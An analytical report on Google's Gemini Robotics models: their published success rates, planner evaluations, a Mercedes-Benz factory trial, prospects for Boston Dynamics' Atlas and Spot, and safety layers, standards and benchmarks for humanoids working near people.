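Google has published success rates for Gemini Robotics models on ALOHA, Franka arms and Apollo, but not on Atlas. It ran nearly all of the tests itself.

The 2025 reports mainly showed that the approach worked. Google tested the first version with new backgrounds and lighting, reworded instructions, and objects in unfamiliar positions or shapes, and reported that it did more than twice as well as competing models. Version 1.5 got further through multi-step tasks when it wrote down its next step before moving. Recordings from one robot also improved another robot's performance.

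Many of these results were progress scores, which give partial credit for each stage of a task. A robot that lifts an engine cover out of the bin and then drops it earns some points, but in a factory the attempt would be a failure. The 2026 results for the VLAs are success rates, so they are easier to relate to factory work.

### Version 2 did better with grippers than with fingers

In July 2026, Google published eleven success rates for the version 2 VLA. The same trained parameters produced all of them, according to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Utomo (2026) lists all eleven in *Gemini Robotics 2*, a post on the blog of a company that sells AI for customer support.

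| Robot and hand | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a shelf | 76.3% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from a table | 68.4% |
| Apollo 2, Inspire hands | Pick up from the floor | 45.7% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Unscrew a light bulb | 92% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Tie a trash bag | 44% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Ziplock bag | 40% |
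| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Screw in a light bulb | 36% |
| Apollo 2, SharpaWave hands | Dustpan | 32% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 89.6% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | Tool kitting (collecting tools into a set) | 78.9% |
| Franka Duo, two-fingered gripper | General pick and place | 74.2% |

Neither account gives the number of attempts, but it can be guessed from the percentages. All five results for the SharpaWave hands are multiples of 4%, consistent with 25 attempts per task (23 successes for unscrewing a bulb, 9 for screwing one in). The shelf and table results fit 29 and 26 successes in 38 attempts each.

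Tests this small leave a lot of room for chance. A common way to express this is the Wilson 95% interval, a range of true success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. For a success rate *p* in *n* attempts, its ends are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

With 25 attempts, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 20% to 55% for screwing in a bulb and from 27% to 63% for tying a trash bag, so the order of the four hardest tasks means little. The interval for unscrewing a bulb runs from 75% to 98%, so that task was easier for the robot.

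Utomo attributes the difference between the two bulb tasks to their motions. A loose grip is enough to unscrew a bulb, but to screw one in, the hand must keep it aligned as it turns. Many car parts also have to stay aligned while being turned, including the nut that Atlas threaded onto a bolt in October. Google conceded in a chart caption that "multi-finger dexterous manipulation remains challenging".

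Utomo also concludes that the extra degrees of freedom in the five-fingered hand led to worse results. The numbers don't quite support this, because the hands and the grippers never did the same task. Sealing a plastic bag may be harder than inserting a part. To find out whether the five-fingered hand reduces performance, Google would have to test it and the gripper on the same task, with similar amounts of training data.

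The whole-body results are more worrying for a humanoid that has to fetch parts. Apollo 2 failed more than half the time when picking things up from the floor. If the guess about the number of attempts is roughly right, the gap between floor and shelf is unlikely to be due to chance. A plant could avoid the problem by putting its bins on stands, but that would remove part of the reason to buy a robot that can crouch.

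Parada acknowledged that speed was another weakness but gave no times. In *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*, the reporter Constantin (2026) judged the robots "still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks". Rao, the DeepMind robotics director, considered dexterity a distant goal.

### How well the planner judges its own work

Google tested ER 2, the planner released with version 2, by having it direct a person operating a robot remotely, a real robot and a simulated one. ER 2 scored 74.0% with the human operator, 60.0% with a vision-language-action (VLA) model on a real robot and 42.9% in simulation. Its predecessor, ER 1.6, scored 5 to 12 points lower on each test.

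The planner lost 26 points even with a person doing the manual work, and the score fell another 14 points when a VLA replaced the person. If the scores reflect completed work, more of the failures came from planning than from movement. The share from planning may be even higher, because a human operator can guess what a vague instruction means, as Utomo points out. A factory job such as parts sequencing follows a fixed routine and should need less planning than these tests did.

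Hansen and Xu report that ER 2 chose the right one of the five progress bands 57.4% of the time. The best general model in the comparison, OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, scored 46.2%, and random guessing would score 20%. Choosing a neighboring band also counts as an error, although mistaking a job that is 41% complete for one that is 39% complete would usually not cause a robot problems.

Misjudging whether the job succeeded is a more serious error. ER 2 got this right in 87.7% of tests with still images and 82.4% with video. On video, it was barely ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a general model that scored 81.0%.

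### Version 2.5 on more than 200 tasks

Google introduced version 2.5 on 10 November after testing it in the laboratory on more than 200 tasks, from serving food with tongs to transferring liquid with a pipette. Success rates increased "between 30% and 100%" over earlier models, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026). 智东西 specifies that these gains are relative, so a 30% gain would raise a success rate of 50% to 65%, not 80%. The robots also worked 20% to 30% faster.

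智东西 gives the success rates before and after for seven tasks:

| Task | Earlier model | Version 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Undo a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Brush trash into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

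These examples are probably not typical. The cup task improved by 159% in relative terms, well above the highest gain for any whole group of tasks, and an increase from zero is too large to express as a relative gain. The average task among the 200 must have improved much less or started from a much higher rate.

The jump from 0% to 93% also doesn't show why the model improved. If the earlier model had no demonstrations of closing that toolbox, new demonstrations could account for most of the gain. The gain would be much stronger evidence of a better model, and more likely to carry over to car parts, if both models had the same data.

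It is also unclear which earlier model Google compared with version 2.5 in November. That model scored 0% at brushing trash into a dustpan, yet version 2 had succeeded in 32% of attempts at a dustpan task in July. Either Google used a model other than version 2, or it made the task harder. The July and November figures therefore cannot be treated as one trend.

### The Mercedes-Benz trial

In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, the test closest to Hyundai's plans, Apollo 2 sorted brackets into containers. Google reported a 96% success rate but, as 凤凰网科技 noted, did not give the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the pace of the line. Gasgoo described the project as a proof of concept.

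The published accounts omit other details that would change the meaning of the figure, including how often a person had to step in and whether a second attempt at the same bracket counted as a success. They also don't separate kinds of failure, even though a bracket left in the bin delays the work by a few seconds, while a wrong bracket in the container could end up on a car.

The number of attempts determines how much weight the 96% can bear:

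- With 24 successes in 25 attempts, the 95% interval runs from about 80% to 99%.
- With 96 in 100, it runs from about 90% to 98%.
- With 960 in 1,000, it runs from about 95% to 97%.

All three assume that each attempt is independent. In a factory, failures often cluster, for example when a camera gets dirty or a supplier's brackets are slightly bent, so the real uncertainty is larger.

It also matters whether Google counted brackets or full containers. If a single bracket succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* brackets in a row all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. For ten brackets at 96% each, that is

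0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so about a third of the containers would have at least one mistake. If 96% was instead the rate for complete containers of ten, each bracket must have succeeded about 99.6% of the time. Outsiders cannot tell which reading is correct, and the second describes a robot with one tenth as many errors.

The conditions favored Apollo 2. Apptronik introduced the robot to collect training data with Google DeepMind, and in July it opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin for that purpose (Abdullahi, 2026, *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’*). The team also had a few weeks to train the model on this job. Even so, 96% in a working plant is much stronger than the 74.2% that version 2 achieved at general pick and place four months earlier.

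### What a 4% failure rate would mean on the line

Neither Mercedes-Benz nor Hyundai has published how reliable it would need a humanoid to be. For illustration, suppose a line builds one car a minute and a robot supplies one part for each car. The robot would handle 480 parts in an eight-hour shift, and at a 96% success rate, it would get about 19 of them wrong. To average no more than one mistake per shift, it would need a success rate of 99.8%.

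A second attempt could close most of this gap. If the robot notices every failure and its second attempt is as likely to succeed as its first, both attempts fail only 0.04 × 0.04 = 0.16% of the time, or less than one part per shift. In parts sequencing, the robot has some time to retry because it fills racks before the cars arrive. But if it fails with a bracket once, perhaps because the bracket is tangled with another, it is more likely than average to fail on the second attempt.

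Failed placements are hard to detect reliably. Suppose ER 2 checks 1,000 placements, 40 of which failed, and judges both good and failed ones with the 82.4% accuracy it had in Google's video test. It would catch 33 of the failures and miss 7, but it would also raise a false alarm on 169 of the 960 good placements. Staff would have to check about 200 placements, more than four fifths of them unnecessarily. A planner adapted to one kind of bracket and one container should do considerably better, and a plant can add a barcode reader or a scale to help catch errors.

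The robot also has to work fast enough. In this example it has 60 seconds for each part, including walking. If an older model took 90 seconds, a 25% increase in speed would cut that to 72, and the plant would still need a second robot. The time per bracket in the Mercedes trial would therefore be as useful to Hyundai as the success rate. Human workers were still faster than factory humanoids in August, according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

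Showing that a robot is reliable enough would not take long. If it makes no mistakes in *n* attempts, its failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 480 would take 1,440 attempts without a mistake, or three shifts in this example. A trial of a few weeks should give a manufacturer enough data to determine whether the robot is reliable enough, so the trial count missing from the Mercedes result was easy to supply.

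Success rates become harder to improve as they approach 100%. A roboticist on the forum Hacker News, whom Utomo quotes anonymously, wrote that folding T-shirts 90% of the time is easy but that reaching 99%, or folding them quickly, is "incredibly more complex". The last few percent are unusual cases that operators rarely encounter while recording demonstrations.

### Outside tests and rival models

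Google offers its newest VLAs only to selected partners and testers, which makes independent testing difficult. Outsiders have easier access to the planners and the general Gemini models.

In one test, an older planner, ER 1.5, scored a small WidowX robot arm while the arm learned to pick up and place a toy monkey. The arm succeeded 5% of the time before training and 10% after, according to Wizwand's *Robotic Manipulation on WidowX Real-world Pick-and-place monkey BridgeData V2 (test)*, an automated list of benchmark results. It reached 75% when a human scored it and 50% with RoboReward 8B, a model made for scoring. This is a single task and ER 2 is much newer, but the result fits Google's finding that judging success is difficult.

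*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (2026) tested Gemini 4 Argon, the general model that helped to train version 2.5, in more than 3,000 trials in October. They covered spatial reasoning, planning and robot control. In one simulated task, plugging in a charger, all ten attempts the paper illustrates failed. Argon turned the plug to within 4 degrees of the right angle, well within the tolerance, but left it almost 16 cm from the right position, where the limit was half a centimeter. One attempt proves little about Argon's success rate, but it illustrates why Google trains a separate VLA, which scored 89.6% on its precise insertion tasks.

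Comparing Gemini Robotics directly with commercial rivals is nearly impossible. When Utomo looked in August for success rates on individual tasks, she found none from Figure, Tesla or the Chinese robot maker Unitree. The start-up Physical Intelligence had published results relative to a baseline. Google deserves some credit for publishing a 32% result alongside a 92% one, since a competitor that releases only videos avoids this kind of criticism.

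Researchers promoting their own model have tested some of Gemini Robotics' rivals. *TAO-DA* (2026) finetuned several models on the same recordings from an AGIBOT G1 humanoid and ran 20 trials per condition. On one-armed tasks, the average success rate was 82.0% for Nvidia's GR00T N1.5, 80.5% for Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and 88.4% for the researchers' own model. These rates are close to version 2's results with a gripper, but the tasks and robots were different, so the comparison doesn't establish which model is better.

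Google's weak results with fingers look like a problem for the whole field, since dexterity is just as uneven in other models. In *Beyond Actions* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 39% of attempts on a benchmark of 11 tasks, with rates on individual tasks ranging from about 1% to 89%. It averaged 64% on tasks for one arm and 10% on tasks for two. The paper's own model raised the overall rate to 51% over 1,650 attempts, but it completed an assembly task only 9% of the time.

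*Z-sight* (2026) tests humanoids that walk and handle objects. It reports 84.4% on a simulated task of carrying an object between tables, compared with 38.9% for a competing model. Its tests on a real humanoid had only 10 trials per task, too few to tell how reliably the robot works.

In October Audi announced a trial of Agile One, a mobile humanoid from Agile Robots, at its production laboratory in Ingolstadt, according to Le Fil Robotique's *Audi teste des robots humanoïdes mobiles* (2026). The robots' job is parts sequencing, which Hyundai also plans for Atlas. If Audi publishes the number of parts, errors, time per part and human interventions, its results will be more useful for judging Atlas than the 96% from Mercedes-Benz.

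## Gemini models on Boston Dynamics robots so far

Gemini models already plan errands and read gauges for Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot. But no video, paper, talk or interview found by early December 2026 shows a Gemini model controlling Atlas, eleven months after the companies announced they would work on it.

### The public record on Atlas

In July, Google demonstrated version 2's whole-body control on Apptronik's Apollo 2 rather than Atlas. Parada mentioned Boston Dynamics only at the end of her announcement, where she thanked three robot makers for their support. The factory trial that accompanied version 2.5 in November also used Apollo 2.

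It is unclear whether DeepMind has received its robots yet. Boston Dynamics had promised it part of the 2026 production. At the end of October, *공급망 구축부터 고난도 작업까지···2030 아틀라스 청사진 나왔다* (권, 2026), an article on the Korean news site Newsway, still described this year's robots as going to Hyundai and DeepMind for tests of how useful they are in real work, but gave no delivery date.

The most informative first-hand remark comes from Spot engineers Issac Ross and Nikhil Devraj. In Boston Dynamics' *Tools for Your To Do List with Spot and Gemini Robotics*, which they wrote some time after early April 2026, they described the company as "early in our formal partnership" with DeepMind and looked forward to "what the future holds with Atlas". This suggests that Boston Dynamics was not regularly using a Gemini-controlled Atlas, although engineers on another product may not know or may not be free to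 say.

The lack of a demonstration is weaker evidence about work in the laboratories. The joint research was due to start some months after January, and DeepMind needs robots and recordings before it can train a model for them. Both companies also have a reason to wait until Atlas can clearly beat Apollo 2's results from July. An early Gemini model may well have controlled an Atlas in private. No one has publicly confirmed TechSpot's January report that Gemini-powered Atlas robots would soon start tests in Hyundai's factories.

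### The software behind Atlas's demonstrations in 2026

In demonstrations where the controlling software is known, the robot ran Boston Dynamics' own software. At CES, an engineer steered the robot on stage while software kept it balanced. The refrigerator lift the company presented in the spring used a reinforcement-learning policy that Rodriguez and colleagues trained in simulation.

On 9 November, Boston Dynamics released a video of Atlas with wheels instead of feet. The robot dashes sideways, balances on one wheel, and spins 360 degrees in a jump. It managed the jump on its first attempt, according to The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics' Atlas robot pulls off 360-degree spinning jump on wheels* (2026). Engineers trained the movements with reinforcement learning in simulation, then transferred them to the robot. They combined this with classical motor control based on a model of the robot,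 according to Slashdot's *Boston Dynamics Adds Wheels to Atlas Humanoid* (2026), which quotes The Robot Report. The company does not plan to sell the wheeled version.

A jump that works the first time is good evidence that the simulation closely matches the hardware. It is little evidence that Atlas can find the right engine cover, because the robot did not have to identify an unfamiliar object or follow a written instruction. Drilling a hole in wood, as Atlas does in the October video, is closer to what a VLA does, but no source found so far attributes the drilling to a Gemini model.

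Rodriguez did not name Gemini or Google when Koetsier asked him about Boston Dynamics' own AI and foundation models, even though Koetsier had just mentioned Apptronik's partnership with DeepMind. The interview took place on the day Apptronik announced its new data-collection site in Austin. Rodriguez answered with his distinction between physical and reasoning intelligence. "So we're investing on both sides," he said, and he described the physical side as a core strength of the company.

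An omission in a short interview proves little, but his answer does show that Boston Dynamics has not handed its AI work over to Google. The physical side of that work seems to be speeding up. Rodriguez and his colleagues wrote that they can train a policy one day and test it on the robot the next.

It is harder to tell who is building the reasoning side. Rodriguez said the company had invested heavily in it over "the last couple of years", a period that includes both the work with Toyota Research Institute and the first months of the Google partnership. His reason was that a factory job may change two weeks after a robot starts it, and nobody wants to spend another few months on programming and validation. Google's planner is meant to help with this problem, so it could serve as the reasoning side without replacing the company's physical side.

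### How Gemini directs Spot

Boston Dynamics was one of Google's trusted testers by June 2025, when Graesser and Xia linked to the testers' examples of perception, planning and function calling. Also in 2025, Boston Dynamics engineers connected Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 to Spot during a hackathon. The work led to a video of Spot tidying a living room by following a handwritten to-do list on a whiteboard. One instruction was to make sure all the shoes at the front door were on the shoe rack.

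Spot comes with an application programming interface (API), a set of commands that outside software can use to control the robot. The engineers wrote small scripts, called tools, that translate Gemini's requests into these commands. The tools covered only five actions: going to a location, taking a picture, identifying an object, grasping it and putting it down.

To deal with the shoes, Gemini requests a picture, finds a shoe in it and calls the tool for picking it up. Spot's own software works out how to walk there, move the arm and grasp the shoe. The tool then returns a short message, for example that the robot has picked up the object, or that it can't because its hand is full. Gemini uses the message to choose the next action. Boston Dynamics compared the model to a person driving Spot with a tablet, who taps an object and leaves the details to the robot.

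The engineers didn't have to train the model on Spot or describe the robot's body in any detail, but they did have to describe the tools carefully. "Take a picture" was too vague, so in the final version they explained that the gripper camera is the most informative one on arrival and that the front cameras are too low to show what is on a raised surface. Small changes in wording made a noticeable difference. Writing descriptions is much quicker than programming every step, but an oversight in one can cause mistakes that no one notices until the robot is in the wrong place.

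Gemini can make Spot do only what the API's tools allow, which keeps the robot predictable but leaves it stuck when a job requires something else. If a shoe were wedged behind the rack, Gemini might recognize the problem but have no tool for pulling the rack aside.

In July 2026 Hansen and Xu showed the newer ER 2 using Spot's navigation and arm commands to fetch popcorn after a spoken or written request, and Google published the code. Neither demonstration included a success rate, and Boston Dynamics called the living-room project an experimental step, so the demonstrations show that the connection works but not how reliably.

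### Reading gauges for paying customers

In the most mature use of Gemini on a Boston Dynamics robot, Spot walks a fixed route through a plant and photographs the equipment, and a Gemini model interprets the pictures but does not control the robot's movements. Boston Dynamics' *AIVI-Learning Now Powered by Google Gemini Robotics* says the company added Gemini and ER 1.6 to the visual inspection tool of Orbit, its software for managing robots. The new version went live for all enrolled customers on 8 April 2026, six days before the public announcement, which The Robot Report covered in *Boston Dynamics and Google Deepmind are using Gemini to make Spot smarter* (2026).

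The tool reads gauges and liquid levels, counts pallets, and looks for puddles, debris and damaged conveyor belts. TechSpot was therefore right in January that Gemini would come to Spot, even though the partnership announcement covered only Atlas.

Graesser and Xu (2026), in *Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6*, credited the collaboration with Boston Dynamics for the idea of teaching the model to read instruments. The model first zooms in on the gauge. It then marks points on the image, such as the needle and the tick marks, and runs a short program to calculate the proportions between them. For a round gauge with evenly spaced marks, the calculation could look like this:

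reading = *v*₁ + (*v*₂ − *v*₁) × (θ − θ₁)/(θ₂ − θ₁)

Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the values at the marks on either side of the needle, θ₁ and θ₂ are the angles of those marks, and θ is the angle of the needle. If the marks for 4 and 6 bar are at 120° and 156° and the needle is at 147°, the reading is 4 + 2 × 27/36 = 5.5 bar. If the model misplaced the needle by 9°, the reading would be off by half a bar, so it helps to zoom in before marking the points.

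In Google's test, ER 1.5 read 23% of instruments correctly and the general model Gemini 3.0 Flash read 67%. ER 1.6 read 86% correctly without zooming in and running code, and 93% with those steps, which halved its errors. The general model's lead over ER 1.5 suggests that much of the progress came from better Gemini models overall, and less from robot-specific training.

If Google's test images are typical of a plant, a 7% error rate would still produce 14 wrong readings on a round of 200 instruments. Graesser and Xu did not state how close a reading had to be to count as correct. A misread gauge is much easier to correct than a dropped part, because Spot can take another picture and staff can compare the reading with yesterday's. Customers can also look at the reasoning behind an answer.

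To use the tool, customers have to share their data with Boston Dynamics, which trains its models on it. Boston Dynamics says no one else receives the data. It does not explain how this works with a Google model, for example whether the pictures pass through Google's servers.

### From planning for Atlas to moving it

The Spot projects suggest a fairly short route to a first Gemini-directed Atlas. Boston Dynamics could turn Atlas's existing skills, such as walking to a rack or grasping a known part, into tools for an ER model to call. This would match Playter's description of Gemini as the layer that orchestrates tasks. Atlas would not gain any new physical skills this way, and the company would still have to train a policy for each kind of grasp.

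The reason to put a Gemini VLA on the robot is to give it new skills, which is much harder. Neither company has published a design, so most of what follows is inferred from how Atlas and the models work separately.

The partners first have to choose what the VLA outputs, such as an angle for every joint or positions and orientations for the hands and feet. Positions and orientations are probably easier, because the policy from the Toyota collaboration already used them. They would also make recordings from other robots more useful, since "hand above the bin" means the same thing on any robot.

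Other software then has to find suitable joint angles. For small movements, the relation is

Δ*x* = *J*(*q*) Δ*q*

where Δ*x* is the change in the hand's position and orientation, Δ*q* is the change in the joint angles, and *J* depends on the arm's current posture. A hand pose takes six numbers. If each arm has seven joints, as seems likely, there are six equations for seven unknowns, so the elbow can be in many places for the same hand pose. The controller can use this freedom to keep the elbow away from a shelf.

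Outputting joint angles directly would give the VLA more control, but it would cause an unusual problem because Atlas's joints can turn all the way around. Angles of 359° and 1° are almost the same posture, but their average, 180°, points the opposite way. Engineers can avoid this by representing each angle by its sine and cosine. The fingers need a separate solution either way, because Atlas's new hand differs from the five-fingered hand that version 2 has controlled.

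Playter has said that Boston Dynamics will keep the low-level motor control. Rodriguez told Koetsier that balance and walking are "not that difficult anymore" for his team, so it has little reason to hand them over. The companies have not said publicly how much control the VLA would have over the feet. If the VLA outputs a reach that would tip the robot over, the controller has to change the movement, and the hand misses the VLA's target. A VLA that was not trained on such cases may keep outputting the same reach.

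The usual remedy is to record demonstrations through the same controller that the robot will use at work, so that the recordings include the controller's corrections. This ties the two companies' software together. Whenever Boston Dynamics changes how Atlas balances, the old recordings match the robot's behavior slightly less well, and the partners may have to retest or retrain the VLA.

### Demonstrations on this body

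Google has needed data from the specific robot each time it moved a Gemini model to a humanoid. It had to specialize the first Gemini Robotics for Apollo, according to Google DeepMind (2025). For version 2's demonstrations, it used teleoperation, video examples and simulation. Models still can't do a wide range of complex tasks without specific training, according to press coverage quoted in Slashdot's *Google's Gemini Can Now Stomp Around as a Humanoid Robot*. Staff at RMAC are recording demonstrations for Atlas, but there is no public figure for how many a Gemini model would need.

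The time needed to collect training data depends heavily on how many demonstrations each task requires. As a rough calculation, suppose Atlas has to learn 300 factory tasks, each demonstration takes two minutes including resetting the scene, and each robot records for five hours a day. At 200 demonstrations per task, the upper end of what Google's On-Device 2 typically needs to adapt to a new two-armed robot, 20 robots would record the required 60,000 demonstrations, or 2,000 hours, in 20 working days. At 5,000 per task, the most that Google collected for its difficult ALOHA tasks, the same 20 robots would need 500 working days, and 200 robots would need 50. Playter's plan to build 200 to 300 robots makes more sense if he expects to need closer to 5,000 demonstrations per task.

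Human operators also can't demonstrate everything Atlas can do, such as turning its chest to face backward while its feet stay put. Rodriguez and colleagues started from an animation for the refrigerator lift because it let them use the robot's full range of motion. A VLA trained only on teleoperation would tend to make Atlas move like a person and leave some of that range unused. The partners could add recordings of policies that Boston Dynamics has trained in simulation to the training data. This would be a good use for the company's own models even if Google's take over the factory tasks.

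### On the robot or on a server

The companies have not disclosed where the Gemini models for Atlas would run, or whether the robot's onboard computer could run the larger VLA quickly enough. If the VLA ran on the robot or inside the plant, and only the planner ran on a distant server, Atlas could finish its current step and then wait when the connection failed.

Updates are another reason to run the VLA on or near the robot. Boston Dynamics improves the gauge-reading models in the cloud without customers doing anything, and it advertises this as an advantage. But an unannounced update to a model that moves a 90 kg robot would be a serious drawback. Plant operators who had tested Atlas on a job for weeks would want it to keep running the same version until they chose to test a new one.

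## Keeping people safe around model-driven robots

A new version of a model could also change how Atlas moves near people. Conventional robot arms avoid this problem because they work behind a fence. When someone opens the gate, a switch cuts the power to the motors, whatever program the arm is running. Boston Dynamics wants Atlas to work without a fence in aisles that people use, so other protections have to replace it.

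### What each layer can guarantee

The most basic layer limits how fast the robot moves and how hard it pushes. It doesn't prevent contact but tries to make it harmless. The energy of a moving object is

*E* = ½*mv*²

so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter. A 30 kg part carries 15 joules (J) at 1 m/s and just under 4 J at half that speed. Motor controllers can enforce such limits without knowing anything about the scene. For the same reason, they can't tell a rubber hose from a sharp bracket, which can cut a hand even at low speed.

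Another layer detects people and stops the robot before they reach it. The robot has to react while the person is still at least this far away:

*D* = *v*ₚ(*t*₁ + *t*₂) + *v*ᵣ*t*₁ + *b*

Here *v*ₚ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's speed toward the person, *t*₁ is the time the robot needs to detect the person, *t*₂ is the time it needs to stop, and *b* is the distance it covers while braking. Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Suppose Atlas moves toward the person at 1 m/s, detects them in 0.2 seconds and brakes at a constant rate for half a second. Then *D* is 1.12 + 0.20 + 0.25 = 1.57 m, plus a margin for sensor error. If detection took one second, *D* would be 3.65 m plus the margin. This is a good reason to detect people with a fast, dedicated detector instead of a large model in a data center.

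Engineers can also quantify the reliability of a detector and stop circuit built for this purpose. Certifiers such as TÜV Rheinland validate these safety functions against standards including ISO 13849. Robot makers often have to meet that standard's performance level d, which requires an average of less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

The model's own judgement is another layer of safety. It can recognize dangers that the other layers miss, such as an instruction to put a can of solvent beside a welding station. A force limit and a person detector would both allow that, because the robot moves gently and nobody is near. But no one can calculate the judgement's failure rate from the model's design, so developers have to estimate it from tests.

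### Why cutting the power makes Atlas dangerous

An arm on a fixed base is usually harmless once its brakes have engaged and its motors have no power. Atlas needs its motors to stay upright. If its center of mass is 1 m above the floor, a fall releases

*m* × *g* × *h* = 90 × 9.81 × 1 ≈ 883 J

which is about 20 times the energy of the same robot walking into someone at 1 m/s. Atlas is 1.9 m tall, so it could also hit a person standing farther away than the 1.57 m in the example above.

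Even with brakes on every joint, Atlas could fall when stopped. The brakes would hold it rigid, so it would stay up if its weight were over its feet but topple if it stopped mid-step or if somebody bumped into it.

A safer stop keeps the motors on until the robot has finished its step and is standing still or has lowered itself to the floor. This works only if the battery, motors, sensors and balance software are all still working, whereas an ordinary emergency stop is valuable because it doesn't rely on the software that may have caused the trouble. On a walking robot, the balance software therefore becomes part of the safety system and has to be reliable enough for that role. Engineers also need to plan for the robot falling anyway, for example by keeping people out of its reach.

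### The robot standard and the one still in draft

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218. The Robot Report quotes Roberta Nelson Shea, who leads a working group at the standards body ISO, as saying it has "immense global acceptance". ISO published a thorough revision in February 2025 to replace the 2011 edition, according to IBF Solutions' *New edition of standards for robot safety and collaborative robots*. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 covers its application, including the cell it works in. Buying a compliant robot is therefore not enough to make a plant's application safe, because an arm that is safe holding a sponge may be unsafe holding a knife.

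The standard grew out of work on fixed-base arms, which don't fall over. ISO is drafting another for industrial mobile robots but has excluded robots that balance actively from its scope. Those robots will have their own standard, ISO 25785-1. ISO says it will apply to robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". Atlas fits that description.

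ISO 25785-1 was a working draft in June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1* (ISS, 2025). ISO lists it as a committee draft, which the responsible experts are reviewing and which must still pass a wider vote before publication. The German standards institute, DIN, lists a project begun in March 2026 to adopt it as a European standard.

The draft covers only the robot. Integrating such robots into a workplace will raise many of the hard questions about Atlas, and ISO plans to cover that in a separate Part 2. The draft also excludes robots whose speed and direction of travel are controlled solely by an operator, so it may not apply while a person steers Atlas to record demonstrations, even though the robot is just as heavy.

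Companies can use humanoids without a finished standard. But for now, Boston Dynamics and its customers have to use their own risk assessments to argue that Atlas is safe for a particular job, and they can apply parts of ISO 10218 only where they fit.

### What Atlas does when someone walks by

In its January product release, Boston Dynamics described an onboard safety system that uses practices from the self-driving car industry to detect people and vehicles. If someone comes within a certain radius, Atlas pauses until they pass, which the company calls "fenceless guarding". The robot also has padding and few places where its joints could pinch a finger.

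These measures are sensible, but the release omits the details a safety engineer would ask about first: the radius, a performance level for the detector, whether "pause" means standing still under power or something more cautious, and what Atlas does with a heavy part in its hands if the person stays.

If people enter the radius 30 times an hour and Atlas pauses for ten seconds each time, it loses five minutes of work per hour. A plant manager will therefore want a smaller radius, but a larger one better protects people if Atlas falls.

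Atlas has handles on its back so that staff can safely move it when it has no power, but they block part of the cameras' view, and the software has to deal with the blind spots, according to Vision Systems Design. Atlas can walk backward as easily as forward, so a blind spot behind it matters more than it would on most machines. Boston Dynamics hasn't disclosed whether other sensors cover the blind spots.

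People also need to know whether the robot has noticed them. Aaron Abroff, who heads industrial design at Boston Dynamics, said his team wanted Atlas to acknowledge someone entering its space, perhaps with a ten-degree nod. A nod could reassure a worker, but it would be dangerous if Atlas nodded and then failed to stop.

### Google's safety layers and their limits

When Google released the first version of Gemini Robotics in 2025, it described a layered approach to safety that kept conventional protections such as collision avoidance and force limits, according to an Ars Technica article reposted as pixelsham's *Google Gemini Robotics*. Google has never proposed replacing these protections with its models. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese, which each have holes, but an accident happens only if a hazard gets through all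 of them.

The ER model can also stop the robot when it detects that someone has come too close, using a stop command that developers give it as a tool. Hansen and Xu reported that ER 2 halted a humanoid when a person was near and resumed work only once the area was clear. Parada called this kind of safe stop "a key requirement in collaborative safety standards".

That requirement includes proof that the stop works reliably, which Google does not offer. Its page on responsible robotics describes stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits safety-critical uses, including work in areas where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone. Taken literally, this rules out relying on ER 2 to keep a 90 kg robot from hitting workers. Boston Dynamics may have negotiated different terms,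 but they would not make the model more reliable.

Stopping and restarting the robot, the two halves of the demonstration, also carry different risks. If ER 2 stops the robot unnecessarily, the plant loses a few seconds, but restarting it while someone is crouching behind a rack could injure that person. A cautious plant would let the model send a stop request at any time but would require a certified detector to confirm that the area is clear before the robot moves again.

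### The ASIMOV tests

Google tests the models' judgement with a series of benchmarks called ASIMOV, named after Isaac Asimov, the science fiction writer who devised the laws of robotics. For one part of the first benchmark, released in March 2025, researchers altered real pictures to include something undesirable and paired each with a context and an instruction, according to TensorFlow's catalog entry for the data, *asimov multimodal auto val*. Some of the instructions were acceptable and others were not. In a factory version, the model might be given a picture of a worker's hand in a bin and have to judge whether the robot should lower a part into the bin.

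A test that uses a still picture can show whether a model identifies an instruction as unsafe, but not whether it would detect a hand in time, because the picture doesn't change while the model processes it.

*ASIMOV Benchmarkv2*, the next version, added scenarios that change over time, using generated images and videos in which a safe situation becomes unsafe. The researchers tested whether leading models perceived the risk, reasoned correctly about it and triggered an intervention. Google's safety page gives an example of how a model should answer. In a video of a child near an electrical outlet, the model identifies electric shock as the risk and puts the last moment to intervene at 3.5 seconds.

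ASIMOV-2.0 also tests whether models obey physical limits that depend on the robot. A developer might specify that Atlas must not lift more than 20 kg with one hand. The model would then have to estimate a part's weight from its appearance, compare it with the limit and use two hands if necessary. The researchers trained models to write out this reasoning, which improved their scores and lets people check it.

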